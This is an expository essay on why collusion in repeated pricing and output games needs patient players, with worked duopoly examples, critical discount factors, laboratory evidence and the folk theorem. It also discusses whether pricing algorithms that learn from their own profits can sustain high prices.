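# Why collusion in repeated games needs patient, sophisticated players, and whether myopic learners can collude

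## The repeated pricing game and three meanings of myopic

Collusion is when rival firms keep their prices above the level that competition would produce. It is hard to sustain because a firm that has agreed to a high price can usually earn more by undercutting it, and where the law forbids such agreements, no court will enforce them. The standard explanation of how cartels survive comes from the theory of repeated games, in which players face the same decision again and again and can base today's choice on what happened earlier. A firm that expects its rivals to retaliate may decide not to undercut them. Bagwell and Wolinsky (2002), in *Game Theory and Industrial Organization*, describe the infinitely repeated game as the main framework for modelling collusion, and credit earlier writers such as George Stigler, in 1964, with stating the same idea informally.

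Retaliation requires players to care about later profits, keep track of what rivals did and, it seems, understand how rivals will respond. Economists often call players who lack one or more of these abilities "myopic". Whether such players can collude is disputed, partly because many firms now leave pricing to learning algorithms that are simple in some of these respects.

### One month in the market

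Two firms sell the same product. Each month, both choose how many units to make without knowing the other's choice, and the price is then 300 minus their total output. Production costs nothing. Although these firms choose output rather than price, cheating on a cartel works much as it does when firms set prices, in that the cheating firm sells more and hurts its rival. A single month of play is the stage game.

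Firm 1 earns q₁(300 − q₁ − q₂), where q₁ and q₂ are the two firms' outputs. For a given q₂, this profit is zero when firm 1 produces nothing and when it produces 300 − q₂, which drives the price to zero. The profit curve is symmetric between those points, so it peaks halfway, at firm 1's best reply of q₁ = (300 − q₂)/2. The price there is also (300 − q₂)/2, so the best reply earns a profit of ((300 − q₂)/2)².

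In the static Nash outcome, each firm's output is a best reply to the other's, so neither can gain by changing its output alone. With equal outputs, q = (300 − q)/2, so each firm makes 100 units, the price is 100 and each earns 10,000. A cartel acts like a single firm. It makes 300/2 = 150 units in total, sells them at 150 and earns 22,500, so each member makes 75 units and earns 11,250. But if one member keeps to 75 units, the other's best reply is to make (300 − 75)/2 = 112.5. The price then falls to 112.5, and the firm that broke the agreement earns 12,656.25 while the firm that kept to it earns 8,437.50.

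| Situation | Own output | Rival's output | Price | Own profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static Nash outcome | 100 | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Cartel | 75 | 75 | 150 | 11,250 |
| Cheating on the cartel | 112.5 | 75 | 112.5 | 12,656.25 |
| Keeping to it while the rival cheats | 75 | 112.5 | 112.5 | 8,437.50 |

So a cartel member earns 1,250 a month more than it would under competition, and could earn another 1,406.25 by cheating, for at least one month.

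The market is a scaled-up version of a textbook example. In MIT OpenCourseWare's *Networks Problem Set #9*, the price is 1 minus total output, and each firm produces 1/3 in the static Nash outcome. In MIT OpenCourseWare's worked solution, each firm in the cartel produces 1/4 and earns a profit of 1/8. Multiplying outputs by 300 and profits by 90,000 gives the figures above.

### Repetition, discounting and credible threats

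Now suppose the market reopens every month and each firm sees afterwards how much both produced. The record up to a given month is a history. Slantchev (2004), in *Game Theory*, defines a strategy as a rule that assigns an action to every possible history. If the firms could pick only 75, 100 or 112.5 units, there would be nine possible histories after one month and 59,049 after five. Most strategies of interest can still be stated briefly. A firm playing grim trigger produces 75 as long as both firms have always produced 75, and otherwise produces 100 for ever. A firm playing tit-for-tat produces 75 in the first month and then whatever its rival produced the month before.

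To choose between strategies, a firm has to value the stream of profits each one produces. It uses a discount factor δ, so that a unit of profit next month is worth δ today, a unit the month after is worth δ², and so on. A constant profit c is then worth c(1 + δ + δ² + …). If z is the sum in brackets, δz is the same series without its first term, so z − δz = 1 and z = 1/(1 − δ). At δ = 0.9, the static Nash profit of 10,000 a month forever is worth 100,000, and the cartel profit of 11,250 a month is worth 112,500. At δ = 0, the two streams are worth only 10,000 and 11,250, because only the current month counts.

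δ can also be the probability that the market survives from one month to the next. If a firm faces this risk but doesn't mind waiting for its money, its expected total profit follows the same formula. If the firm is also impatient, δ is its discount factor multiplied by the survival probability. In theory, a given δ has the same effect whether it comes from impatience or from the risk that the market ends. Frechette and Yuksel (2016) ask whether people in the laboratory treat the two alike.

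Laboratory experiments usually imitate an endless game by ending play at random, a method that Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, trace to Roth and Murnighan in 1978. Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005) applied it to the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game much like the cartel's problem, in which both players do better if both cooperate, but each gains by defecting whatever the other does. Subjects cooperated 9 percent of the time in one-shot games and 38 percent of the time when the chance of a further round was 3/4. The latter games lasted four rounds on average, so subjects might have cooperated more just because the games were longer. To test this, Dal Bó also ran games with a fixed length equal to the average length of the random ones. Subjects cooperated less in the first round of these fixed-length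 games than in the random games, and in the last round they cooperated about as rarely as in one-shot games.

The effect of δ on cooperation grows as people play more repeated games. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled the choices of 2,415 subjects and estimate that, for one set of payoffs, raising the continuation probability from 0.105 to 0.895 increases first-round cooperation by about 13 percentage points in the first repeated game and by about 61 points in the fifteenth.

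Theory agrees that a known ending is bad for cooperation. In the last month nothing a firm does can affect later profits, so both firms make 100. Play in the last month therefore does not depend on what happened in the month before, so both firms make 100 in that month too, and the argument runs back to the start. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Repeated Games* gives the general result for any stage game with a single equilibrium. (With no costs at all the duopoly strictly has others, in which both firms make at least 300 units and neither can lift the price off zero alone. The smallest production cost removes them.)

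An open horizon makes retaliation possible, but a threat deters only if the rival believes it. Suppose firm 1 announces that if firm 2 ever cheats, it will make 200 units a month from then on. Firm 2's best reply to 200 is 50 units, for a profit of 2,500, which should be low enough to deter it. But once firm 2 has cheated and is making 50 units, firm 1 earns 10,000 from its 200 and could earn 15,625 by making 125. It would want to abandon the punishment, and firm 2 can see that in advance.

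Subgame-perfect equilibrium, which Reinhard Selten introduced in 1965, excludes threats like this one. It requires each strategy to be a best reply to the others after every history, including those in which somebody has cheated. Grim trigger's punishment meets this requirement, because a firm whose rival will make 100 for ever can do no better than make 100 itself. A small change to the rule can make it fail. Slantchev considers a naive version that punishes the rival's cheating but ignores the player's own. If both firms in the duopoly use it and firm 2 cheats, firm 1 moves to 100, but firm 2's rule has it return to 75 for a month, because firm 1 had not cheated. Firm 2 would earn 9,375 that month by following its rule and 10,000 by making 100 instead.

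By the single-deviation principle, we only need to check whether, after each history, a firm could profit by departing from its strategy for a single month. For grim trigger, the only doubtful case is a month in which the cartel is still intact. The firm then weighs 1,406.25 now against 1,250 a month from next month on, and it departs if it is impatient enough.

### Two senses of collusion

Two firms make 75 units each forever if both follow grim trigger, if both follow tit-for-tat, or if both make 75 whatever has happened. Someone who watched only the price would see 150 in all three markets. MIT OpenCourseWare lists the equivalent three pairs for the prisoner's dilemma, where quite different strategies produce identical paths of play. The third pair is not in equilibrium, because a firm whose rival always makes 75 could make 112.5 and collect 12,656.25 every month without being punished.

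The firms in the third market are not colluding under the definition in Harrington (2019), *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*. Harrington reserves the word for firms whose strategies contain a reward–punishment scheme, so that keeping prices high today brings friendly conduct from rivals tomorrow and cutting them brings hostile conduct. High prices alone do not qualify. If firms persuade a government to impose a price floor, for example, customers pay more, but no firm is rewarding or punishing another for its prices. Harrington compares collusion to a contract that the parties have to enforce themselves. Such deterrence-based collusion requires a penalty that outweighs the gain from cheating, and the firms must find it in their own interest to carry out that penalty when the time comes.

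Prices above the static Nash level are supracompetitive, whatever causes them. A competitive price can exceed cost, as in the duopoly, where a price of 100 is competitive even though production is free. Harrington likewise allows competitive prices to exceed cost when firms have some market power of their own.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, are stricter about what counts as evidence of a scheme. A scheme has to prescribe a path of play and make departures from it unprofitable by responding to them. They argue that prices can dip and recover for reasons other than punishment, so seeing one firm cut its price, the other follow, and both drift back up does not establish punishment, even though it looks like it.

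Many writers instead judge collusion by its outcome. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) uses "algorithmic collusion" to mean any supracompetitive prices, citing Abada and colleagues' argument that high prices harm consumers whatever rule or learning process produced them. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) uses "naive collusion" for high prices that last without punishment to sustain them. In *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024), Cho and Williams build a model that rules out every channel for explicit or tacit collusion and still generates collusive prices.

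Both usages are reasonable. Customers have good reason to care about the price, whatever strategies produced it. But the difference matters when one firm looks for a more profitable strategy, because its rivals retaliate in the first market above and not in the third. The legal distinction is different. In the United States, as Harrington explains, collusion in the strict sense does not by itself violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main statute against cartels. The offence is the agreement, and plaintiffs almost always need evidence that the firms communicated.

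### Three ways to be myopic

"Myopic" is at least as ambiguous. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application*, a set of lecture notes on the same kind of market with any number of firms, uses "myopic Nash equilibrium" as the name for the static Nash outcome. That usage nearly rules out collusion by myopic players by definition. When applied to players, the word can refer to any of three traits, and a player can have one without the other two.

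One meaning of myopic is placing no weight on the future (δ = 0). A sales director whose bonus depends only on this month's profit is myopic in this sense. The director may have ten years of records, a correct demand curve and a good idea of the rival's strategy, and will use them all to predict the rival's next move. If the prediction is 75 units, the director produces 112.5 to maximize this month's profit, even if that starts a price war next month.

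Myopic can also mean having a short memory, so that the player can condition its action on little or none of the past. For example, a firm's owners may be patient and fully understand their market, but have committed the firm to a rule that depends only on last month's outputs, such as tit-for-tat. With no memory at all, the firm produces the same output whatever has happened.

The remaining trait is own-payoff learning, in which a player adjusts to the profits its own past actions earned and has no model of its rivals. A player can learn this way and still be patient and have an excellent memory. For example, a shopkeeper might record every price ever charged and the profit that followed, consult the whole record, and want to earn as much as possible over a lifetime, but never consider what the shop across the road is doing.

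Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, show how own-payoff learning differs from impatience. If firm A charges $7 while its rival charges $8, an asynchronous learning algorithm uses only the profit A made at $7. A synchronous one also uses the rival's price and its knowledge of demand to calculate what A would have earned at $6 or any other price. They run both kinds with zero weight on future profits and the prices differ markedly, so impatience alone cannot explain the prices under asynchronous learning. Conversely, the algorithms in Frick (2026), *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, aim at long-run average profit and so do not discount the future, yet they observe only market prices and their own profits.

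Most actual designs mix the traits. The best-known simulations of algorithmic pricing, by Calvano and colleagues, use Q-learning, in which a program keeps an estimated value for each action in each situation and updates it from experience. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report that δ is 0.95 in this set-up, so the programs give the future a good deal of weight. But they store only the two prices from the previous period, and with 15 possible prices for each firm, they can distinguish only 225 situations. They also learn from their own profits, with no model of the rival. Whether such a program is myopic therefore depends on which sense of the word is meant.

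Both firms making 100 units every month, regardless of past play, is always a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the repeated duopoly. Bagwell and Wolinsky remark that repeating this static outcome may be the only such equilibrium when players are very impatient or have short memories. Their remark is about equilibrium, so it applies to collusion that rests on deterrence. It does not cover players who learn from their own profits and may never reach an equilibrium, or high prices that no threat supports. This leaves open which of the three traits rules out which kind of collusion.

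## How patient players must be for a threat to deter cheating

No threat of later losses can deter a player that places no weight on the future. For players that place some weight on it, we can calculate how much is enough. In the duopoly, a firm whose rival plays grim trigger weighs a gain of 1,406.25 this month against a loss of 1,250 a month from next month on. Seen from today, that loss is worth 1,250(δ + δ² + δ³ + …), or 1,250δ/(1 − δ), so the threat deters cheating if

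1,406.25 ≤ 1,250δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and collecting terms gives δ ≥ 1,406.25/2,656.25 = 9/17, or about 0.529. At δ = 0.5, the future loss is worth only 1,250, so the firm cheats. At δ = 0.6, it is worth 1,875, so the firm keeps to the agreement.

The same reasoning works for any stage game. The one-period gain from cheating must be no larger than the discounted loss from the punishment. When the punishment is a permanent return to the static Nash outcome, this gives a critical discount factor of

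(cheating profit − cartel profit) / (cheating profit − static Nash profit).

A cartel therefore needs more patient members when cheating is very profitable, or when they would earn almost as much by competing as by colluding.

Punishing cheating by playing the static Nash outcome is called Nash reversion, and its use in this setting goes back to Friedman's *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (1971). Friedman proved that Nash reversion can support any outcome that pays every firm more than the static Nash profit, if the firms are patient enough. The folk theorem extends the result to other punishments. Most early work on repeated games left out discounting, so the question of how patient players must be did not arise. Fudenberg and Maskin single out Friedman as an exception.

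A critical value of 0.529 a month is easy to meet. In *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) convert discount factors into interest rates. If a firm can borrow and lend freely at a rate R per period and faces no risk, its discount factor δ is 1/(1 + R). The duopoly's critical value, 9/17 or about 0.529, then corresponds to an interest rate of 89 percent a month. A firm that pays ordinary rates for its capital is far more patient than that. Its discount factor could still fall below 9/17 if its managers care mainly about this month's results, or if they think the market has an even chance of disappearing before next month.

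### Shorter and harsher punishments

Firms might prefer a temporary punishment to the permanent one in grim trigger. Suppose they play the static Nash outcome for one month after any cheating and then restore the cartel. The cheat loses 1,250 next month, which is less than the 1,406.25 it gained, so even a firm with δ = 1 would cheat. With two months of punishment, deterrence requires 1,250(δ + δ²) ≥ 1,406.25, or δ of at least about 0.673. The required δ falls to 0.584 with three months of punishment and 0.535 with six. Six months of punishment therefore deters cheating nearly as well as permanent punishment, because firms with discount factors this low give little weight to later losses.

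Firms can also make the punishment harsher. Suppose that after any cheating both firms make 125 units for one month and then go back to 75. With 250 units on the market the price is 50, and each firm earns 6,250 instead of the 11,250 it would earn in the cartel. Cheating therefore costs a firm 5,000 the next month. It is unprofitable if 1,406.25 ≤ 5,000δ, which means δ must be at least 9/32, or about 0.281.

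This punishment works only if each firm is willing to carry it out, which is automatic under Nash reversion. When its rival makes 125 units, a firm earns most by making only 87.5. That raises the price to 87.5 and the firm's profit to 7,656.25, which is 1,406.25 more than it would earn by making 125. To prevent this, the firms' strategies must treat shirking in the punishment month like any other cheating, so that the punishment starts again the following month. Shirking then costs the firm 5,000δ, just as cheating on the cartel does. The gain is also the same, so a δ of 9/32 is enough to deter both.

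The two gains match because the cartel output of 75 and the punishment output of 125 are equally far from the static Nash level of 100, and in this market that distance determines how much a firm gains by departing from a common output. If each firm had to make 150 units in the punishment month, the price would fall to zero and a δ of 1/8 would deter cheating on the cartel. But a firm could then earn 5,625 by making 75 units instead, and preventing that would take a δ of 1/2.

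In *Extremal Equilibria of Oligopolistic Supergames*, Abreu (1986) showed that the best punishments that treat all firms alike consist of a stick, a period of low profits, followed by a carrot, a return to high profits. A firm accepts a bad month because refusing would postpone that return. In a passage reproduced in *A note on Abreu (1986)* (2010), Abreu adds that the carrot is the most profitable collusive arrangement that such punishments can support, so solving for the best punishment also identifies that arrangement.

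The lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare use a harsher punishment. Suppose production costs 1 a unit and δ is only 1/9. After any cheating, each firm makes about 1,397 units, which drives the price to zero, and loses about 1,397. A firm could avoid the loss by closing for the month, but the price would still be zero and it would face the same punishment next month. If both firms obey, they return to the cartel, and this is worth just enough to make obeying as good as closing. The cartel can therefore survive at δ = 1/9 in theory, but the firms would need the capacity to make more than 18 times their usual output, so I would treat this as a limiting case.

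A firm can always shut down and earn zero, so no punishment can be harsher than zero profit for ever. That punishment would cost a cheating firm 11,250δ/(1 − δ), which is at least as large as the 1,406.25 gain from cheating only when δ is at least 1/9. Below that value, no threat can sustain the full cartel.

| Punishment for cheating in the duopoly | Lowest δ that protects the full cartel |
|---|---|
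| Static Nash outcome for one month | No δ is high enough |
| Static Nash outcome for two months | 0.673 |
| Static Nash outcome for three months | 0.584 |
| Static Nash outcome for ever | 0.529 |
| 125 units each for one month | 0.281 |
| Zero profit for ever | 0.111 |

Cleverer punishments can thus replace much of the patience needed, but not all of it. Less patient firms can also agree to a smaller cut in output. If each firm cuts its output from 100 to 100 − x and they punish cheating with permanent Nash reversion, the largest cut they can sustain is x = 400δ/(9 − δ), up to the full cartel's 25. At δ = 0.25 each firm makes about 88.6 units and the price is about 123. At δ = 0.1 the price is about 109, still above the competitive 100. The lecture notes *Infinitely Repeated Games* give a general version of this result for two firms whose profits vary smoothly with their actions. For a small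 cut, the gain from cheating is proportional to x², while the benefit of the agreement is roughly proportional to x, so the firms can sustain a small enough cut unless δ = 0.

One objection to all these punishments, including grim trigger, is that they also hurt the firm that carries them out. After one firm has cheated, both would earn 5,000 more next month if they skipped the stick and returned to the cartel at once. If they expect to agree to this, the threat won't deter cheating. *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) defines equilibria that survive such renegotiation and shows that in many games they allow strictly less cooperation. The critical values in the table assume that the firms never renegotiate.

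### More rivals and slower detection

In the standard textbook cartel, n firms set prices for identical goods that they produce at the same constant cost, and customers all buy from the cheapest firm. In the static Nash outcome, the price equals cost and no firm makes a profit. If the firms collude at a higher price and share the total profit π equally, each earns π/n a period. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole market and earns almost π for one period, after which the price returns to cost. A firm therefore stays in the cartel if (π/n)/(1 − δ) ≥ π, where δ is the discount factor, which gives δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

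Two firms therefore need a δ of at least 0.5, three firms 0.667 and ten firms 0.9. Ivaldi and colleagues point out that an extra rival makes collusion harder in two ways: each member gets a smaller share of the collusive profit, and it can take a larger share from the others by cheating. Two firms can sustain collusion at interest rates of up to 100 percent a period, but three firms can do so only up to 50 percent.

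Under price competition, unlike in the output duopoly, the total profit π cancels out of the condition, so firms whose δ is too low to sustain the monopoly price cannot sustain any markup. A stick-and-carrot punishment doesn't help, because Nash reversion already leaves the cheat with zero profit. The number of firms also matters more. When firms choose output, a cheat cannot take all its rivals' sales, and ten firms need a δ of about 0.75 to sustain the monopoly price under Nash reversion.

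So far we have assumed that rivals notice cheating after one period. If they take k periods to notice and respond, the cheat collects π in each of them, a total of π(1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ). Staying in the cartel is still worth (π/n)/(1 − δ), so the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/n, where δᵏ is how much a firm values a unit of profit at the time retaliation arrives. With ten firms that notice within a month, cheating is unprofitable as long as the interest rate is below about 11 percent a month. If they take a year, the limit is about 11 percent a year, and a firm whose capital costs 12 percent a year would cheat. An ordinary firm can therefore be too impatient for a cartel if it has many rivals and they react slowly.

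Like slower detection, less frequent sales mean that players must be more patient for collusion to last. Ivaldi and colleagues give the example of the US government buying vaccines in bulk. Large, infrequent auctions give each bidder more to gain by undercutting today and delay retaliation. Collusion is also harder to sustain when firms can change their prices only occasionally, because a firm that cheats keeps its advantage until the others can respond.

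Ivaldi and colleagues vary the two-firm case in several other ways:

- If demand grows by a fraction g each period, the critical value is 1/(2(1 + g)), so growth of 5 percent lowers it from 0.5 to about 0.476. Competition authorities often assume that growth makes collusion harder. This can be true where growth attracts new firms, but with a fixed number of firms it makes collusion easier.
- If an outsider enters for a single period with probability μ and drives the price down to cost, the critical value is 1/(2 − μ). At μ = 1/2 it is 0.667. Entry reduces what a loyal firm can expect to earn later, so the firm has less to lose by cheating now.
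- If demand is equally likely to be 50 percent above or below its average, protecting the same price in good and bad periods requires a δ of 0.6. Cheating is most tempting in a boom, when there are more sales to steal and the punishment is no worse than usual.

In these examples more patience always helps the cartel, but that depends on firms surviving price wars. Wiseman (2016) studies a market in which a price war can drive firms out of business, and a financially strong firm is more likely to survive one. A patient firm may then find it worth fighting for a future monopoly. Wiseman gives a condition under which, in every Nash equilibrium, patient firms start a price war almost immediately and continue it until only one firm is left.

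### Firms with unequal patience

Obara and Zincenko (2017), in *Collusion and heterogeneity of firms*, give two reasons why rivals might discount the future differently. Some firms pay more for capital than others. Managers also differ in patience, for example because one manager's pay depends heavily on the current share price or another wants quick results to show future employers.

Suppose firms compete on price with identical goods and can divide the market however they like. A firm with discount factor δᵢ and market share sᵢ earns sᵢπ/(1 − δᵢ) by staying in the cartel and π by undercutting it. It therefore needs a share of at least 1 − δᵢ, which is larger for less patient firms. If one firm has a δ of 0.9 and the other 0.2, they need at least 10 and 80 percent of the market, so a cartel is possible. If the less patient firm's δ were 0.05, it would need 95 percent, and a cartel would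 be impossible because the minimum shares would total 105 percent.

Because the firms' market shares can't add up to more than the whole market, collusion requires their average δ to be at least 1 − 1/n. *Collusion among asymmetric firms* (Harrington, 1989) established this threshold for arrangements that stay the same from period to period. Obara and Zincenko extended it to all equilibria, so whenever the average is below the threshold, the price equals cost in every period, however elaborate the firms' strategies.

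Now suppose one of the firms has δ = 0, like the sales director with the monthly bonus. It needs the entire market, and every other firm needs a positive share, so no division satisfies them all. In this market, a single myopic firm, meaning one that ignores the future, makes deterrence-based collusion impossible even if its nine rivals are very patient.

Where collusion is possible, unequal patience affects how firms organize it. *Leader-Driven Collusion* (Ortner, 2026) studies a cartel with one leader that is at least as patient as the others. In the leader's best equilibrium, it first serves the whole market at a low price, which rises step by step to the monopoly level. The other firms stay out because they expect a share later, and the price can't exceed what that future share is worth to them. Once the price reaches the monopoly level, each of them receives 1 − δ of the market, where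 δ is their own discount factor. In an example with seven firms, where the leader's δ is 0.92 and the others' is 0.9, the price starts at about 53 percent of the monopoly price and takes six periods to reach it. From then on, the leader has 40 percent of the market and the others have 10 percent each.

Some real cartels have looked like this. Ortner cites the citric acid, lysine and vitamin cartels, in which prices rose gradually after the largest firms had approached their competitors. In the cartels for beta carotene, vitamin B2 and biotin, larger firms gave up market share over time to keep smaller ones in the agreement. The gradual price rises are weak evidence for the model because a new cartel might also raise prices slowly to avoid attracting the authorities' attention, as Harrington had proposed earlier. The order in which firms receive their shares depends on the model's assumptions.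 In the model in *Collusive Price Leadership Among Firms with Different Discount Factors* (Liu 2024), the less patient firms begin with the largest share and gradually cede it to the more patient ones. Liu also finds that the conditions for collusion are easier to meet when one firm leads on price.

### Patience in the laboratory

These predictions are hard to test on real firms because nobody can observe the firms' discount factors. In an experiment, the continuation probability serves as δ, so researchers can check whether cooperation follows the critical values.

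Dal Bó's experiment, which found more cooperation in games likely to continue, also tested more directly whether cooperation depends on the critical discount factor. After each round, a student publicly rolled a four-sided die to decide whether the game went on. Some groups played a prisoner's dilemma in which each player earned 65 points for joint cooperation, 35 for joint defection, and 100 for defecting against a cooperator. The formula for Nash reversion gives a critical discount factor of (100 − 65)/(100 − 35), or 0.54. In other groups, each player earned 75 for joint cooperation and 45 for joint defection, which lowers the critical discount factor to 0.45. With a continuation probability of 1/2, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium outcome only in the second game. Both players cooperated in 18.8 percent of rounds in that game and 3.2 percent in the first. When there was no chance of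 another round, the second game produced no such advantage.

So behaviour changed when the payoffs moved the critical value from just above δ to just below it. But 18.8 percent is low for players who could all have gained by cooperating. They may have needed more practice, since each student played at most ten paid games under any one rule.

In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) gave 266 New York University students much more practice. Each student played 23 to 77 repeated games with the same payoffs and continuation probability, each with a new randomly chosen partner. If both players defected in a round, each earned 25 points. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator 12. If both cooperated, each earned 32, 40 or 48, depending on the group. The table gives the percentage of students who cooperated in the first round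 of a game, averaged over all the games.

| Continuation probability | Reward 32 (critical δ 0.72) | Reward 40 (critical δ 0.40) | Reward 48 (critical δ 0.08) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 9.8 | 18.7 | 39.0 |
| 3/4 | 25.6 | 61.1 | 85.1 |

Only the groups with a reward of 32 and a continuation probability of 1/2 fell below the critical value, so no threat could support cooperation there. The students in those groups learned that cooperation did not pay, and first-round cooperation dropped from 29 percent in games that began within the first ten rounds of the session to 5.5 percent in games that began after 110 to 119 rounds. In the other five treatments combined, where a threat could support cooperation, first-round cooperation rose only from 39 to 50 percent over the same stretch, so half the experienced students still started by defecting.

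This makes sense because the critical value leaves out what a player loses by cooperating while the other defects. It applies when the other player is certainly playing grim trigger. A real player may suspect that the other intends to defect from the start, and then has to consider that loss.

In a simplified duopoly, each firm can make only 75 or 100 units. Each earns 11,250 if both make 75, and 10,000 if both make 100. If only one makes 100, it earns 12,500 and its rival earns 9,375. With grim trigger, the critical δ is therefore (12,500 − 11,250)/(12,500 − 10,000), or 1/2. But a firm may be unsure whether its rival will play grim trigger or always make 100. If the rival plays grim trigger, doing the same is worth 1,250δ/(1 − δ) − 1,250 more than always making 100. If the rival always makes 100, playing grim trigger is worth 625 less. When the two are equally likely, grim trigger is the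 better choice only if δ is at least 0.6. At δ = 0.55, which is above the original threshold of 1/2, the firm must be about 69 percent sure that its rival will cooperate. At δ = 0.9, it need be only about 6 percent sure. Patience therefore makes the threat effective and also reduces the trust a firm needs to cooperate.

Game theorists call cooperation risk dominant when it is the better choice against a rival who is equally likely to cooperate or cheat. This distinction explains much of the disappointing average in the 2011 experiment. Where cooperation was an equilibrium outcome but not risk dominant, students' first-round cooperation fell from 31 to 22 percent as they gained experience. Where it was also risk dominant, the rate rose from 47 to 71 percent. The pattern holds in the 15 papers that Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled for their survey. By the seventh repeated game, first-round cooperation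 was 16 percent where cooperation was not risk dominant and 56 percent where it was.

Even risk dominance does not guarantee cooperation. Three of the treatments in the survey had a continuation probability of 0.875, well above their critical values, which ranged from 0.25 to 0.67 depending on the payoffs. First-round cooperation in the seventh game was 86 percent in one of them but only 30 and 35 percent in the others. In the 2011 experiment, students were more likely to open with cooperation if their previous partner had done so and, in most treatments, if their previous game had lasted a long time. They also did not rely much on grim trigger, the strategy used to calculate the critical values. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that tit-for-tat and unconditional defection together account for about 80 percent of experienced play.

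If people fail to collude because they are uncertain about the other player, talking should help, even though it changes neither the profits at stake nor the players' patience. Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, tested this in laboratory markets where different numbers of firms competed on price. Firms that could communicate earned higher profits at every market size. Outside the laboratory, Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018) note that factors that should make collusion easier, such as a small number of firms, do not reliably predict where cartels occur. Records cover only the cartels that were caught, which may distort the comparison. The same factors also make it easier to keep prices high without an illegal agreement, so firms in the markets best suited to collusion may have the least need for a cartel.

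## What the folk theorem proves and what it leaves open

Each critical discount factor in the last section applied to one agreement and one punishment. The folk theorem covers all agreements at once. It shows that if the players in a repeated game are patient enough, almost any division of profits can arise in equilibrium. It got its name because game theorists knew an early version in the 1950s, before anyone had published it. Economists use the theorem to show that firms can collude without an enforceable contract, but it is much less useful for predicting when they will.

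### The exact statement

A player's average payoff is its discounted total multiplied by 1 − δ, so a firm that earns 10,000 every month averages 10,000. A set of average payoffs, one for each player, is feasible if the players can produce it with a mixture of stage-game outcomes, for example by taking turns or following a public coin toss. In the duopoly, the firms can share any total up to 22,500 in any proportion.

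A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can force on it when it plays its best reply. If firm 2 makes 300 units, the price is zero whatever firm 1 does, and firm 1 can always earn zero by closing. Each firm's minmax payoff is therefore zero. No equilibrium can give a player less than its minmax payoff, because the player could get at least that much by playing its best reply every period.

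Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved the version of the theorem that economists now usually mean. For any feasible payoffs that give every player more than its minmax payoff, there is a discount factor δ* below 1 such that, for every δ between δ* and 1, some subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the players exactly those average payoffs. This holds for all two-player games, but games with three or more players must also meet a condition that most games satisfy.

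The theorem fixes the payoffs before choosing δ*, so the patience required can differ from one set of payoffs to another. If the duopolists split the cartel's 150 units evenly, a δ of 1/9 can be enough, but a firm with a steady 1 percent share would need a δ of about 0.96 even if it would lose all its later profit by cheating. At any δ below 1, some feasible divisions cannot be sustained.

### What minmax punishment adds

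Friedman's theorem, which uses Nash reversion, covers only payoffs that give every player more than the static Nash outcome. We assume from here on that production has a trivial cost, so that 100 units each is the only static Nash outcome in the duopoly. Each firm must then earn more than 10,000 for the theorem to apply. Fudenberg and Maskin lower that bound to zero.

Friedman's theorem does not cover the Stackelberg outcome, in which one firm acts as leader and the other adapts to it. In the duopoly, the leader makes 150 units and earns 11,250, while the follower makes 75 and earns 5,625. Returning to the static Nash outcome would reward the follower, which could trigger the return by making 76 units once and then earn 10,000 a month. To hold the follower to 5,625, the leader has to threaten something worse than the static Nash outcome.

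The same harsher threats can also support outcomes that are bad for both firms. If each makes 140 units, the price is 20 and each earns 2,800, little more than a quarter of what it would earn under competition. A firm could earn 6,400 this month by cutting back to 80 units, but a patient firm will keep making 140 if cutting back would trigger a long enough period at a price of zero. The theorem therefore allows for overproduction as well as cartels, and gives no reason to expect one over the other.

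### How the proof works

The oldest folk theorem relies on the threat that if a player cheats, the others will minmax it for ever. This threat deters cheating, but the others may not want to carry out the punishment. A firm that punishes a cheater by flooding the market for ever keeps paying production costs and gets nothing for its output.

With two players, Fudenberg and Maskin solve this by having both players minmax each other for a limited time. In the example where each firm makes 140 units, any departure leads both to make 300 for a set number of months and then return to 140. One such month costs the cheat 2,800, less than the 3,600 it gained, but two months are enough to deter cheating if δ is at least about 0.74. If either firm shirks during those months, the phase starts again. A shirking firm can't earn anything while its rival makes 300 units, so it would only save its trivial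 production cost and delay the return to 2,800 a month.

In other games, minmaxing a rival can lower a player's own payoff. The punishment phase then has to be long enough to wipe out the gain from cheating, but short enough that a player at the start of it still expects more than its minmax payoff overall. Otherwise the player would do better by never carrying out the punishment. Fudenberg and Maskin show that some length meets both requirements when δ is close enough to 1.

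Restarting the same phase was an important change from earlier proofs by Aumann and Shapley and by Rubinstein, which assumed no discounting. In those proofs, a player who failed to punish received a longer punishment, and so on without end. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example where this method fails with discounting. The punisher loses 2 a period while its victim, replying as well as it can, gets 0. Each punisher therefore has to be threatened with a longer punishment than the one it is carrying out. But with discounting, lengthening a punishment eventually adds almost nothing to its severity, so the threats can't keep growing as the method requires.

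With three or more players, there may be no set of actions in which everyone minmaxes everyone else at once. The proof then uses rewards. Suppose three firms have agreed on a payoff of 7,000 each and firm 1 cheats. Play goes through these steps:

1. Firms 2 and 3 minmax firm 1 for long enough to cancel its gain.
2. All three then move for good to an arrangement that pays firm 1, say, 6,000 and the other two 6,100 each.
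3. If firm 2 shirks while punishing firm 1, the process starts again with firm 2 as the target, and firm 2 ends up with 6,000.

Punishing firm 1 may cost firm 2 a lot for a few months, but an extra 100 a month forever is worth more if δ is close enough to 1.

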